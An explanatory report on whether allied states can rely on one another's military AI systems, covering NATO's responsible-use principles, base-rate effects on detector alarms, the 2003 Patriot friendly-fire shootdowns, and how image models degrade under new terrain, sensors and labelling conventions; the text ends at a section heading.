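# Can allies trust one another's military AI systems?

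## What does it mean for one state to rely on another's AI system?

Members of military alliances have long used one another's intelligence, equipment and troops. A growing share of what they exchange now comes from artificial intelligence (AI) software that picks out vehicles in satellite images, sorts sonar contacts, steers drones or proposes options to a headquarters. The builder state is the ally whose institutions or companies developed and tested such a system. The relying state is the ally that uses the system, acts on its outputs or fights beside it. Most of the cases in this report come from NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, whose 32 members in Europe and North America have promised to defend one another.

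Major General Paul Lynch of Britain's Royal Marines, then NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, described the difficulty in May 2026 at the GEOINT Symposium, an American conference on geospatial intelligence. This is information about places and activity drawn from satellite images, maps and similar data. In Lynch's hypothetical case, two NATO members each have a national AI model trained on their own images, with their own labelling conventions and analytical priorities. They send contradictory reports to the same NATO commander, who must decide which to use, on what basis, and with what confidence. Breaking Defense, in *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, quoted Lynch as saying that allies can no longer ask only who may share what. He said they must also ask whose model produced a report, on what training data, with what documented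 assumptions, and what confidence threshold is usable in what context.

Such a contradiction can arise without either model malfunctioning. People decide what each training label covers, and two countries may decide differently. Suppose one country's annotators labelled armoured recovery vehicles as tanks, while the other's labelled them as trucks. The two models will then count different numbers of tanks in a photograph that shows these vehicles, and each count will be correct by its own country's definition. Different reporting thresholds can have a similar effect. An image model assigns a score to each possible detection, and its operators choose the score above which a detection enters a report. If both models give a possible tank a score of 0.75, it will appear in the report of a country whose threshold is 0.6 but not in that of a country whose threshold is 0.9. A commander who has only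 the two reports cannot tell whether they differ for one of these reasons or because one model is wrong.

Some of these choices reflect national policy. In an article published before NATO's AI principles, CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argued that legal and political decisions partly determine how developers label data, what data they use and what outcome they treat as acceptable. One NATO member could therefore field a system that another cannot use.

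Lynch wanted agreed standards for how states train and document their models, how they attribute AI-enabled products, and which thresholds are good enough for which purpose. Press accounts differ on whether Lynch also called for a single shared model. Military Times, in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), paraphrased Lynch as calling for one common AI model. Breaking Defense quoted the words "common AI model documentation", and Zoldi (2026), in *NATO's GEOINT Imperative*, gave the same phrase. The difference matters because a single model would end the contradictions between national models but leave the commander without a second opinion and make every member depend on whoever built it. Common documentation would keep the national models and give the commander some means of comparing them. The direct quotation is better evidence than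 the paraphrase, and it fits the rest of the speech, in which Lynch put governance ahead of new capability.

### The partnerships and the national bodies

Two smaller groupings provide further cases. AUKUS is a security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its "Pillar II" covers advanced technologies, including AI. The Five Eyes are the same three countries plus Canada and New Zealand, and they share intelligence unusually closely. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA, 2025) counts the geospatial organisations of the other four members among its international partners.

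States still largely build, test and approve their own systems. When Australia put an AI system on a P-8A maritime patrol aircraft in 2025, a branch of its navy led the development with the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre and the military's procurement arm. In the United Kingdom, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory organised the first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy, as Naval Technology reported. Accreditation usually means official permission for a system to run on a given network, based mainly on a judgement about information security. NGA uses the word more broadly, for a pilot scheme meant to ensure that geospatial AI models are reliable, safe and trustworthy. Legal review is a separate process. States party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would break international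 law, and the United States, which has not ratified the protocol, reviews weapons under its own rules. All these bodies answer to their own governments, and an ally that later relies on the system has no automatic right to see their files.

### Four forms of reliance

A state that acts on intelligence processed by an ally's AI sees the least of the ally's system. NGA now puts such products in a standard template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of NGA said that no human hands take part in sending them out, Breaking Defense reported. The recipient learns from the label that a machine made the product, but learns nothing about training data or thresholds. It can only choose whether to act, wait, or look for a second source. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* also describes sharing the models themselves for use in partners' existing tools, and a partner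 that receives a model can at least test it on images it already understands.

A state has more control when it operates a system that an ally built. At the first AUKUS trial, at Upavon airfield in England in April 2023, the three countries exchanged AI models between their drones and retrained models in flight, according to AuManufacturing's *Defence AI autonomous system trial the first under AUKUS*. A state that runs an ally's model can log its inputs and outputs, test it over its own terrain and switch it off. But having a working model does not by itself reveal the training data or the failures in the builder's own tests. The partners at Upavon had developed the technology jointly, so each knew more than an ordinary buyer would. Retraining in flight reduced that advantage, because the retrained models were no longer quite the ones that engineers had tested before take-off.

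AUKUS partners have also operated each other's machines remotely. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled autonomous systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the US coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. An operator that far away sees only what the data link delivers. On the P-8A, it is even harder to separate the AI's builders from its users, because the three countries pooled resources to develop the algorithms. These analyse data from all three nations' sonobuoys, the floating listening devices that aircraft drop to find submarines. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, a responsible-AI lead in the Australian air force, called the AI "a helper, not a decider" in the department's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

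Fighting beside an ally's autonomous system means depending on a machine that someone else commands. GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* describes an example from exercises that the US Army hosted. A British RedKite drone located opposing forces, adjusting its search as data came in, and a second drone supplied detailed images. In the operations centre, an "AI officer" checked the finding and authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to carry out a simulated strike. The Australian side could see the detection and the confirming images, but not why the British system had singled out that spot. The trial also aimed to shorten the time between sensing a target and responding. If that leaves the officer less time to check, the strike depends more on the first detection.

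Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said that before the same project, each nation trained its own models on its own data for its own platforms. The partners now want to be able to combine any of the three countries' datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. If each country contributes one of each, the number of possible combinations rises from three to 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and testing one combination does not automatically cover the rest.

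The last form is a platform shared by a whole alliance, such as the Maven Smart System that NATO acquired from the American company Palantir in 2025, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). More may follow. At their Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO leaders pledged to develop a transatlantic "warfighting cloud" and to adopt AI models, as Donmez (2026) reported in *NATO reaffirms alliance unity, collective defense in Ankara declaration*. Members of a shared platform can look at the same display, and each can decide what data to contribute. But no member alone decides how the platform works, and one that doubts a particular function may find it hard to opt out without losing the common picture. With a shared platform, Lynch's commander would not receive two conflicting reports, but an error would reach every member at once.

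### Trust in what, and in whom

A state relies on another's AI system when it acts in ways whose success depends on the system working properly. Trust, unlike reliance, is an attitude: the willingness to depend on a system or partner without checking everything oneself. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system and its makers that would justify such dependence.

A state can rely heavily on a system that it has little reason to trust. Ukraine badly needs Starshield, the military satellite network of the American company SpaceX, but has faced restrictions on access to it since 2022, according to The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry*. Conversely, a headquarters can waste a sound system by ignoring it because it came from abroad.

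An alliance should want calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how dependable the system is in each case. Suppose an image model's detections are right 95 percent of the time over open ground in summer and 60 percent of the time over snowy forest. A headquarters with calibrated trust would accept most of the summer detections and send the winter ones to an analyst. If it knew only the model's average accuracy, it would trust the summer detections too little and the winter ones too much. Calibration therefore requires information about how the model performs in particular conditions, which a bare report from an ally does not contain.

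Officials who speak of trust between allies do not always mean trust in the same thing. At NATO Edge, a technology conference in İzmir, Türkiye, in November 2026, the French admiral Pierre Vandier, head of NATO's military transformation command, called trust "the most important thing" and named trust in architecture, data sharing, AI agents and decision-making tools. Those are all technical systems or arrangements for running them. Major General Rainer Beeck, one of NATO's senior cyberspace commanders, saw the problem as deciding which data should get which classification. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's head of cyber and digital transformation, said the bottleneck is often permission rather than technology, and counted national rules and "trust decisions" among the causes.

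Admiral Vandier has also suggested a partial way around the secrecy problem. He told reporters in Brussels that an ally need not always share its whole "library", because AI can select the useful information, mask some of the data and pass on only what is necessary (Boursorama, *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*, 2026). This would reassure the ally that owns the data, but the ally receiving it would also have to trust the filtering system, since it could not see what had been left out.

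In the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, approvals to share intelligence that should have taken weeks took days. In Zoldi's account, Lynch attributed this to officials on both ends of a request knowing each other and trusting each other's judgement. "No policy document produces that," Lynch said, crediting years of exercises and exchanges. *Technology and Trust* (Posey and Stenzel, 2024), from the US Army War College, also argues that trust between forces comes from serving and drilling together. This evidence is testimony from experienced officers rather than measurement, but it is plausible. It also suggests a problem for AI, because a colleague's good judgement is a much weaker reason to believe a report that no person wrote or checked than one the colleague wrote or checked.

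A relying state may trust both the software and the operators and still doubt the government behind them. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Tallinn defence think tank ICDS, describes how European allies assumed that American policy would stay within the principles the allies had agreed, and that weapons bought from the United States would keep complying with them. It argues that under the second Trump administration, Washington set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy in favour of speed and competition with China. European officials had already voiced doubts about American reliability in June 2025, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Wary of Washington, Europe frets it will be left behind* (2025). ICDS wants Europe to build its own AI industry, which gives it an interest in this argument. Even so, a change of policy in the builder state can weaken the grounds for trust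 while the code stays the same.

### NATO's six principles

The principles in question are the nearest thing NATO's members have to a common account of what makes a military AI system acceptable. In the AI strategy that NATO adopted in 2021, the allies committed themselves to six Principles of Responsible Use, covering the AI applications they develop or consider for deployment:

- Lawfulness. States will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, as applicable. National law varies, so a use that is lawful for one ally may be unlawful for another.
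- Responsibility and accountability. People must apply appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility must exist. Someone has to answer for what the system does.
- Explainability and traceability. Applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. A user should be able to learn why an output came about, and a reviewer should be able to trace where it came from.
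- Reliability. Each application needs explicit, well-defined use cases, and testing must cover its safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life. A pass therefore applies to the stated uses and to no others.
- Governability. People must be able to interact with the system appropriately, detect unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation. Developers and users must take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets. The strategy mentions gender and ethnicity; a data set full of one country's terrain would also matter to Lynch's commander.

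NATO kept all six principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024, and added plans for alliance-wide testing and evaluation. It has also applied the principles to AI-enabled autonomous systems as a common baseline for trustworthiness and interoperability.

NATO's six principles bind allies only loosely. The 2021 text provides that they "do not affect or supersede" existing national and international obligations, and it allows verification and certification at NATO level, national level or both, so two allies can use different tests for the same principle. NATO has a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into practical toolkits, but under NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* the allies "may choose" whether to use them. The Alliance Digital Strategy, which NATO (2026) published in January, goes a little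 further. Its framework is advisory for member states until they join the federated networks that NATO sets up for its operations, when it becomes mandatory. On AI, though, the framework calls for NATO to speed up adoption "with consideration for" the six principles, which leaves each government to judge how much consideration is enough.

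## Why is a capable system not enough?

A government that wants its allies to adopt its AI system will usually start with test results. Good results matter, because no ally should want a system that tests badly. But a high score is weaker evidence for the relying state than for the builder state, and the reasons form a short argument:

1. The builder state measures performance under conditions that it has chosen.
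2. The relying state will use the system in other conditions and under other rules, and it may tolerate fewer errors or different ones.
3. The relying state often cannot see the measurements in enough detail to work out how these differences would change the result.
4. A high score therefore does not, by itself, justify the relying state's reliance.

The system may work well for the ally, but the ally has no good reason to think so if it knows only the score.

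### How well the premises hold

*From Reliability to Fit*, a publication of the US Army War College, notes that current thinking largely equates trust with validated results under a system's expected conditions of use. Those conditions may be very different from the ones that matter. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to presume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. They would learn little about how a system performs in those operations from a test over a fast, steady network, and an ally with older radios would learn even less.

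A builder can weaken this premise by testing widely, for example under jamming, in snow and against unfamiliar vehicles, although even broad testing leaves out conditions that nobody anticipated. Allies can also run tests together, as the AUKUS partners did. The premise therefore applies most to finished products that one state sells or lends to another.

The relying state's installations can differ in terrain, sensors, networks and the rules on when forces may fire. States may also disagree about which failings matter most. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, rates large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as aids to military decisions. Perry scores their character, competence and control, and weights each component. Competence includes truthfulness, robustness and privacy. An ally that cared more about truthfulness and less about privacy could rank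 the same models differently without disputing any test results. But when nothing important differs, as when two allies fly the same aircraft over the same sea under common rules, one ally's results are good evidence for the other.

How much an ally can see also varies. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), British evaluators can test American frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, only through trust and goodwill, both of which are scarce. Ukraine has been more open with its data. In August 2026 it made the United Kingdom the first foreign partner with access to its Avengers AI Labs, so that Britain could train military systems on battlefield data. If a builder showed its ally everything, the detailed evidence might give the ally good reason to rely on the system, and the headline score would add little to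 it.

Armies have always used equipment that someone else tested, but faults in a target detector are harder to notice than faults in a lorry bought from an ally. A lorry that breaks down in the cold does so in plain view, and its new owner soon learns its limits. A false alarm from a target detector looks exactly like a correct one until someone checks the object itself. *From Reliability to Fit* considers the usual standard of reliability adequate for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle verify an identification and retrain a faulty model. A state that relies on an ally's software may be able to verify identifications but not retrain the model, unless the builder has handed over the model and the means to change it. Checking is harder still when the software proposes a plan, because there may be no single right answer to compare it with.

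### One detector, two battlefields

Even if a detector works as well for an ally as it did in the builder's tests, its alarms may be much less trustworthy. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 95 percent of targets and 95 percent of other objects. The builder tests it on 10,000 objects, of which 1,000 are targets. It finds 950 of the targets and raises false alarms for 450 of the other 9,000 objects, so about 68 percent of its 1,400 alarms are true.

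The ally then uses the detector in a place where only 100 of 10,000 objects are targets. It finds 95 of them and raises false alarms for 5 percent of the remaining 9,900.

| | 1,000 targets among 10,000 objects | 100 targets among 10,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| All alarms | 1,400 | 590 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 68% | 16% |
| Share of all objects judged correctly | 95% | 95% |

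The detector has not become any worse, and its accuracy is still 95 percent. But five alarms out of six are now false, because targets are rarer and there are more other objects to mistake for them. Statisticians call the share of objects that really are targets the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of targets that the detector finds and *f* the share of non-targets that set it off, then

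share of alarms that are true = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

To bring the figure back to 68 percent on the second battlefield, the ally would have to cut false alarms from 495 to 45. The detector would have to classify about 99.5 percent of non-targets correctly while still finding 95 percent of the targets. Raising the score needed to trigger an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the detector would usually miss more targets too.

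The ally can do this calculation only if it knows *d* and *f* separately and has a reasonable estimate of *b*. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because on the second battlefield, software that never raised an alarm would classify 99 percent of the objects correctly.

Whether a system is good enough also depends on how much error a state will tolerate. Suppose one state considers striking a non-target twice as bad as letting a target escape. It should then act on an alarm only if more than two in three alarms are true, so a detector whose alarms are true 68 percent of the time just qualifies. A state that considers a wrong strike ten times as bad would need more than ten in eleven to be true, or about 91 percent. The two states could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to fire. This calculation also cannot replace attackers' duty under the law of armed conflict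 to do what is feasible to verify their targets. Both states might still use the detector to show an analyst where to look, since a false alarm would then waste only a few minutes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

This problem occurred in Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and helps its crew to shoot them down. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The version used in Iraq followed programmed rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in today's usual sense. Investigators could at least read its rules afterwards, which is much harder with a trained neural network.

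On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The display at an American Patriot battery marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

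The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The board named eight contributory factors, of which five concerned the American battery:

- The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's descent fitted them. The board thought that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
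- The rules of engagement did not prevent a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
- The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Had they waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
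- The equipment for checking encrypted IFF replies was working, but the battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft also used.

The remaining factors lay outside the Patriot battery. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Planners wrote the return procedures without accounting for the Patriot batteries' positions, and the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading. The classification criteria alone did not cause the shootdown, because a working reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented it.

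US Central Command's account had a different emphasis. The command said that Patriot had misidentified the aircraft because its transponder had failed, according to American Forces Press Service in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it criticised the rules themselves. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". So two close allies could share their evidence openly and still draw different lessons from the same shootdown.

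Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives Central Command's explanation. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported a missile heading for its own position. Each report made the others more convincing, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

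*Patriot Wars* (2017), by Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied both incidents for the Army, gives a different account of the final step. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. The officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. In this account, the safeguard failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, how the software would respond to a routine order. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary of Central Command's inquiry mentions breaches of launch procedure but does not describe them, so it does not settle which account is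 correct.

The agreement between the two batteries is a warning for allies that buy the same system. Their reports may look like independent confirmation when both come from one company's software. Suppose two of the 95 percent detectors watch the battlefield with 100 targets among 10,000 objects. If their errors are independent, both will raise alarms for about 90 targets and 25 other objects, so 78 percent of their joint alarms will be true. If they always make the same errors, the second detector adds nothing and the figure stays at 16 percent.

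The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success" over the whole campaign. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units on the ground, the units potentially had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

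Patriot's error rate depends greatly on the choice of denominator. Its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, an error rate of about 0.005 percent. But by Hawley's count, those two were among only eleven engagements, an error rate of 18 percent. An ally whose pilots had to fly past the batteries would want to know both figures.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

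Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have met few friendly aircraft there, and its users would have accepted great risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds, where an approach that had been reasonable for Safeguard became dangerous. This happened within a single army that had access to its own records, and an ally would have found the mismatch harder to detect.

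### States with AI and states without it

Allies also differ in how well they can build and test such systems. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) uses theories of alliance politics to predict how this difference will strain military cooperation. States with capable AI may resent doing more of the work, while states without it may be unable to take part in some operations. Something similar happened in NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, when many members had few precision-guided munitions and a handful of allies did most of the bombing.

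Shared data is another source of strain. Allies have traditionally protected their sources by exchanging finished reports, but AI systems may need large amounts of raw data, which can reveal how well a state's sensors work. Lin-Greenberg also warns that an enemy could insert false data through the ally with the weakest network security. If the whole alliance trains its systems on that data, the error will spread to members with much better security.

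AI may also leave allies with less time to agree. NATO faced this problem in the 1970s, when improvements in the Warsaw Pact's forces cut the time the Pact was expected to need to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14, and NATO's time for deliberation from a week to four days. The alliance responded by giving its senior commanders more authority to act without political approval. Lin-Greenberg suggests that similar delegation may help with AI, but notes that junior commanders might then use force in ways that political leaders do not want. These commanders would also have less time to question an ally's system.

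Allied countries also differ in how much their people trust AI. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 43 percent of respondents in Turkey and 40 percent in Poland trusted AI, against 25 percent in the United States and 21 percent in Canada. The survey covered the general public, and military officers may think differently. Still, the United States leads in building military AI, and these figures give no reason to think it is also the most trusting user. Lin-Greenberg presents the account as a framework for later testing and leaves open whether decision-makers trust information from AI more or less than information from other sources.

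The United States clearly has more resources for AI than its allies. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of the NATO and Five Eyes allies, "They don't have the resources that we do." Stanley added that they lacked American experience and scale, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). The Pentagon had committed about $800 million through contracts with four AI companies, and no European defence ministry had an AI budget to match. Later that month, MeriTalk reported Stanley as saying that up to two million people a week were using the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Before GenAI.mil, only about 80,000 people in the department had used AI.

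The Next Web pointed out that Stanley's remarks, whatever their intention, support the case for buying American. In contrast, it cited European firms building their own systems, such as Germany's Helsing, and Ukraine's success with cheap autonomous weapons that engineers improve every few weeks. It is unclear whether that approach can compete with America's advantage in computing power.

Stanley's remarks concern who can build the most capable systems. Even if they are right about every ally, an ally still has to check whether a given system suits its own forces. The same shortage of money and experience makes that harder, because testing also needs skilled people, data and computing power. The poorest allies, which may have the most reason to borrow a system, may therefore be the least able to check it. Stanley also said that the Pentagon is helping allies avoid some of the mistakes it made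 with its own AI. A frank account of those mistakes could be more useful to allies than another high score, because it would help them see where to look for problems.

### The case for trusting what works

Many soldiers would find all this too cautious. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that the people who stake their lives on a system should decide whether it is trustworthy. Plummer, a former US Army officer and defence official, fears that engineers will demand secure but brittle systems, and that lawyers will care most about whom to blame. Operators ask the more practical questions of whether a system works when communications fail, whether it reduces its user's mental load, and whether it fails gracefully or catastrophically. Plummer considers a system that falls short on these points untrustworthy "no matter how many accreditation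 stamps it has collected", and wants Congress to require a formal assessment of operators' trust before AI systems enter production. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* similarly urges NATO to put military objectives before abstract benchmarks.

Refusing a capable system can also lead to deaths. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) that AI was helping Ukraine to hold territory and reducing the risks to its soldiers. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that land drones had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months, including medical evacuations and supply runs that would otherwise have exposed soldiers to fire. The figure covers land drones in general, whether or not they used AI. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who trust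 automation too little.

After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Hawley thinks it was only luck that Iraq fired no more of them. Within two weeks, American commanders had gone from trusting the system too much to hardly using it. Distrust may be common among individual soldiers too. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel were more inclined to reject an AI system's targeting advice than to follow it blindly.

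A fair comparison must also count the mistakes that people make without such systems. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected. If that is right, a pilot made the error, not an automated battery. An ally that rejects an imperfect identification system may be left relying on human judgement that is worse.

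These are good reasons to judge a system by how it performs in the field and to consider what is lost without it. They are weaker reasons for one state to trust a system because another state does. American operators know how a system behaves with American radios, training and rules. By Plummer's reasoning, Polish or Canadian operators should try the system before anyone asks them to depend on it. Plummer also lists the ability to work with coalition partners among the concerns of lawyers and officials, and would rank those concerns below the operators'. A system could pass such an assessment even if no allied soldier had used it.

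Operators can also misjudge a system. Patriot crews trusted theirs in 2003, partly because the Army believed it had done well in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley writes that this success made the Army complacent, so it gave crews less training, staffed them with less experienced people and relied more on the automatic mode. There had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but they were easy to ignore because nobody had died.

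### What combat use shows a third party

Tsvok described the front in Ukraine as "the place where you can understand whether your system works" in Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. This is largely true for the force fighting there. Combat brings jamming, mud, exhausted users and an enemy who adapts, all of which laboratories reproduce badly. If units keep asking for a system after months at the front, an ally can reasonably conclude that it survives these conditions and is worth the trouble of using.

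An outsider learns much less about how often the system is right. Patriot's performance in 1991 was still disputed eight years later, when *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed two official Army studies and an analysis by two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The evidence was better in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and called the ninth a probable success. Those independent measurements made the claim more credible than another battlefield report would have.

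Nine engagements are also too few to show that a system is reliable. A system that failed one time in five would still have about a 13 percent chance of succeeding nine times in a row, if each attempt were independent of the others. Larger numbers do not help if they measure something other than accuracy. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its 2026 war with Iran and used AI to help plan its operations, according to a summary of Scharre, in *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare*. That figure shows that the tools could support a large, fast campaign, but not how many of the targets were correct. War on the Rocks recounted a case in which an algorithm reportedly identified a target that turned out to be a school, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people who reviewed it missed the error. The software may still have processed its data as its designers intended.

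Combat experience is also specific to an enemy and a place. A detector that has worked well against Russian armour along a front with few civilians left may do worse near a city, or where allied forces use similar vehicles. An ally can learn more from the underlying records than from a system's reputation. Ukraine has set up the Brave1 Dataroom to share battlefield data with allied countries so that they can train their own software. If an ally keeps some of that data for testing, it can measure both kinds of error itself and work out what they would mean at the base rate it expects.

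## Will a system behave the same way in another ally's hands?

In the example of the two battlefields, the detector's error rates stayed the same and only the share of targets changed. The error rates may also change if an ally feeds the system different data, runs it on different equipment, or has a different version of the software.

### Different terrain, sensors and labels

An image model learns whatever patterns helped it in training, and some of those patterns hold only where the training pictures came from. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. They trained four detectors to find cars and other small vehicles in aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, then tested them on the same task with photographs of Utah. Both sets had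 the same resolution, but the New Zealand photographs mostly show urban vehicles on orderly roads, while the Utah photographs show more off-road vehicles on sandy and rocky ground.

In Utah the detectors scored between 53 and 63 out of 100 on average precision, a measure that rewards finding vehicles without raising false alarms. Detectors of the same designs trained on Utah photographs scored at least 25.7 percent higher. Fang and colleagues then used an image generator to make artificial Utah training pictures, which raised the scores to between 69 and 75. They needed real photographs of Utah to do this, each labeled to show whether it contained a vehicle. A builder state adapting a detector for an ally this way would need pictures of the places where the ally expects to use it.

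The vehicles themselves may also look different. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector at the Dutch research institute TNO to recognise 15 types of military vehicle. On a stricter version of the same measure, it scored 86.6 for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage covers, though people could generally still see the camouflaged vehicles clearly. The detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart. The test included both the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, so a mix-up could label a friendly tank as an enemy one. Adding pictures edited to show camouflage to the training data raised the score for camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. The detector had already learned from large general image collections, but its training on these vehicle types used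 only 360 real photographs, and the score of a detector trained on far more military pictures might drop less.

A new sensor can reduce a system's performance even more. Satellites differ in which bands of light they record, and *GeoCrossBench* (2025) tested image models on bands that were not in their training data. One model's flood-mapping score fell from 82.7 to 26.0. Similarly, a model that summarises English intelligence reports well may do worse with Estonian ones, and a test in English would not reveal the difference.

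Sometimes a system finds its target but scores worse because an ally labels targets differently. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran publicly available detectors on military footage that a European consortium had recorded in France and Norway. The best detector scored only 29.3 out of 100. These detectors had learned mainly from civilian pictures, so the result is little guide to how purpose-built military systems would perform. But part of the shortfall arose because the consortium's annotators included the gun barrel when they outlined a tank, while the detectors sometimes left it out. This lowered the detectors' scores even though they had found the tank. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that the difference matters much to a soldier.

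A model does not always perform worse in another country. *Open-access model for detecting openly dumped dispersed municipal solid waste* (2026) describes a model trained on scenes from sub-Saharan Africa to find rubbish in drone pictures. In 25 scenes outside its training regions, it classified 89.4 percent of the image tiles correctly. It did very well in Haiti and worst where the buildings and waste looked least like those in its training data. In *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025), a model that had learned to outline fields in nine European countries scored 0.33 in Europe and almost as much in North and Latin America, but only 0.16 in Asia and Oceania, where fields are often small and have faint edges. An ally should therefore compare its landscape, sensors and likely targets with those in the builder's tests, because national borders are a poor guide to where a model will fail.

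An ally should also ask where the builder's test pictures came from. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) warns that scores may be too high when training and test pictures show the same places. Fang and colleagues avoided this by keeping whole areas out of training. A builder that has done the same can give an ally much better evidence of how its system will perform in a new place.

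### The same model on another computer

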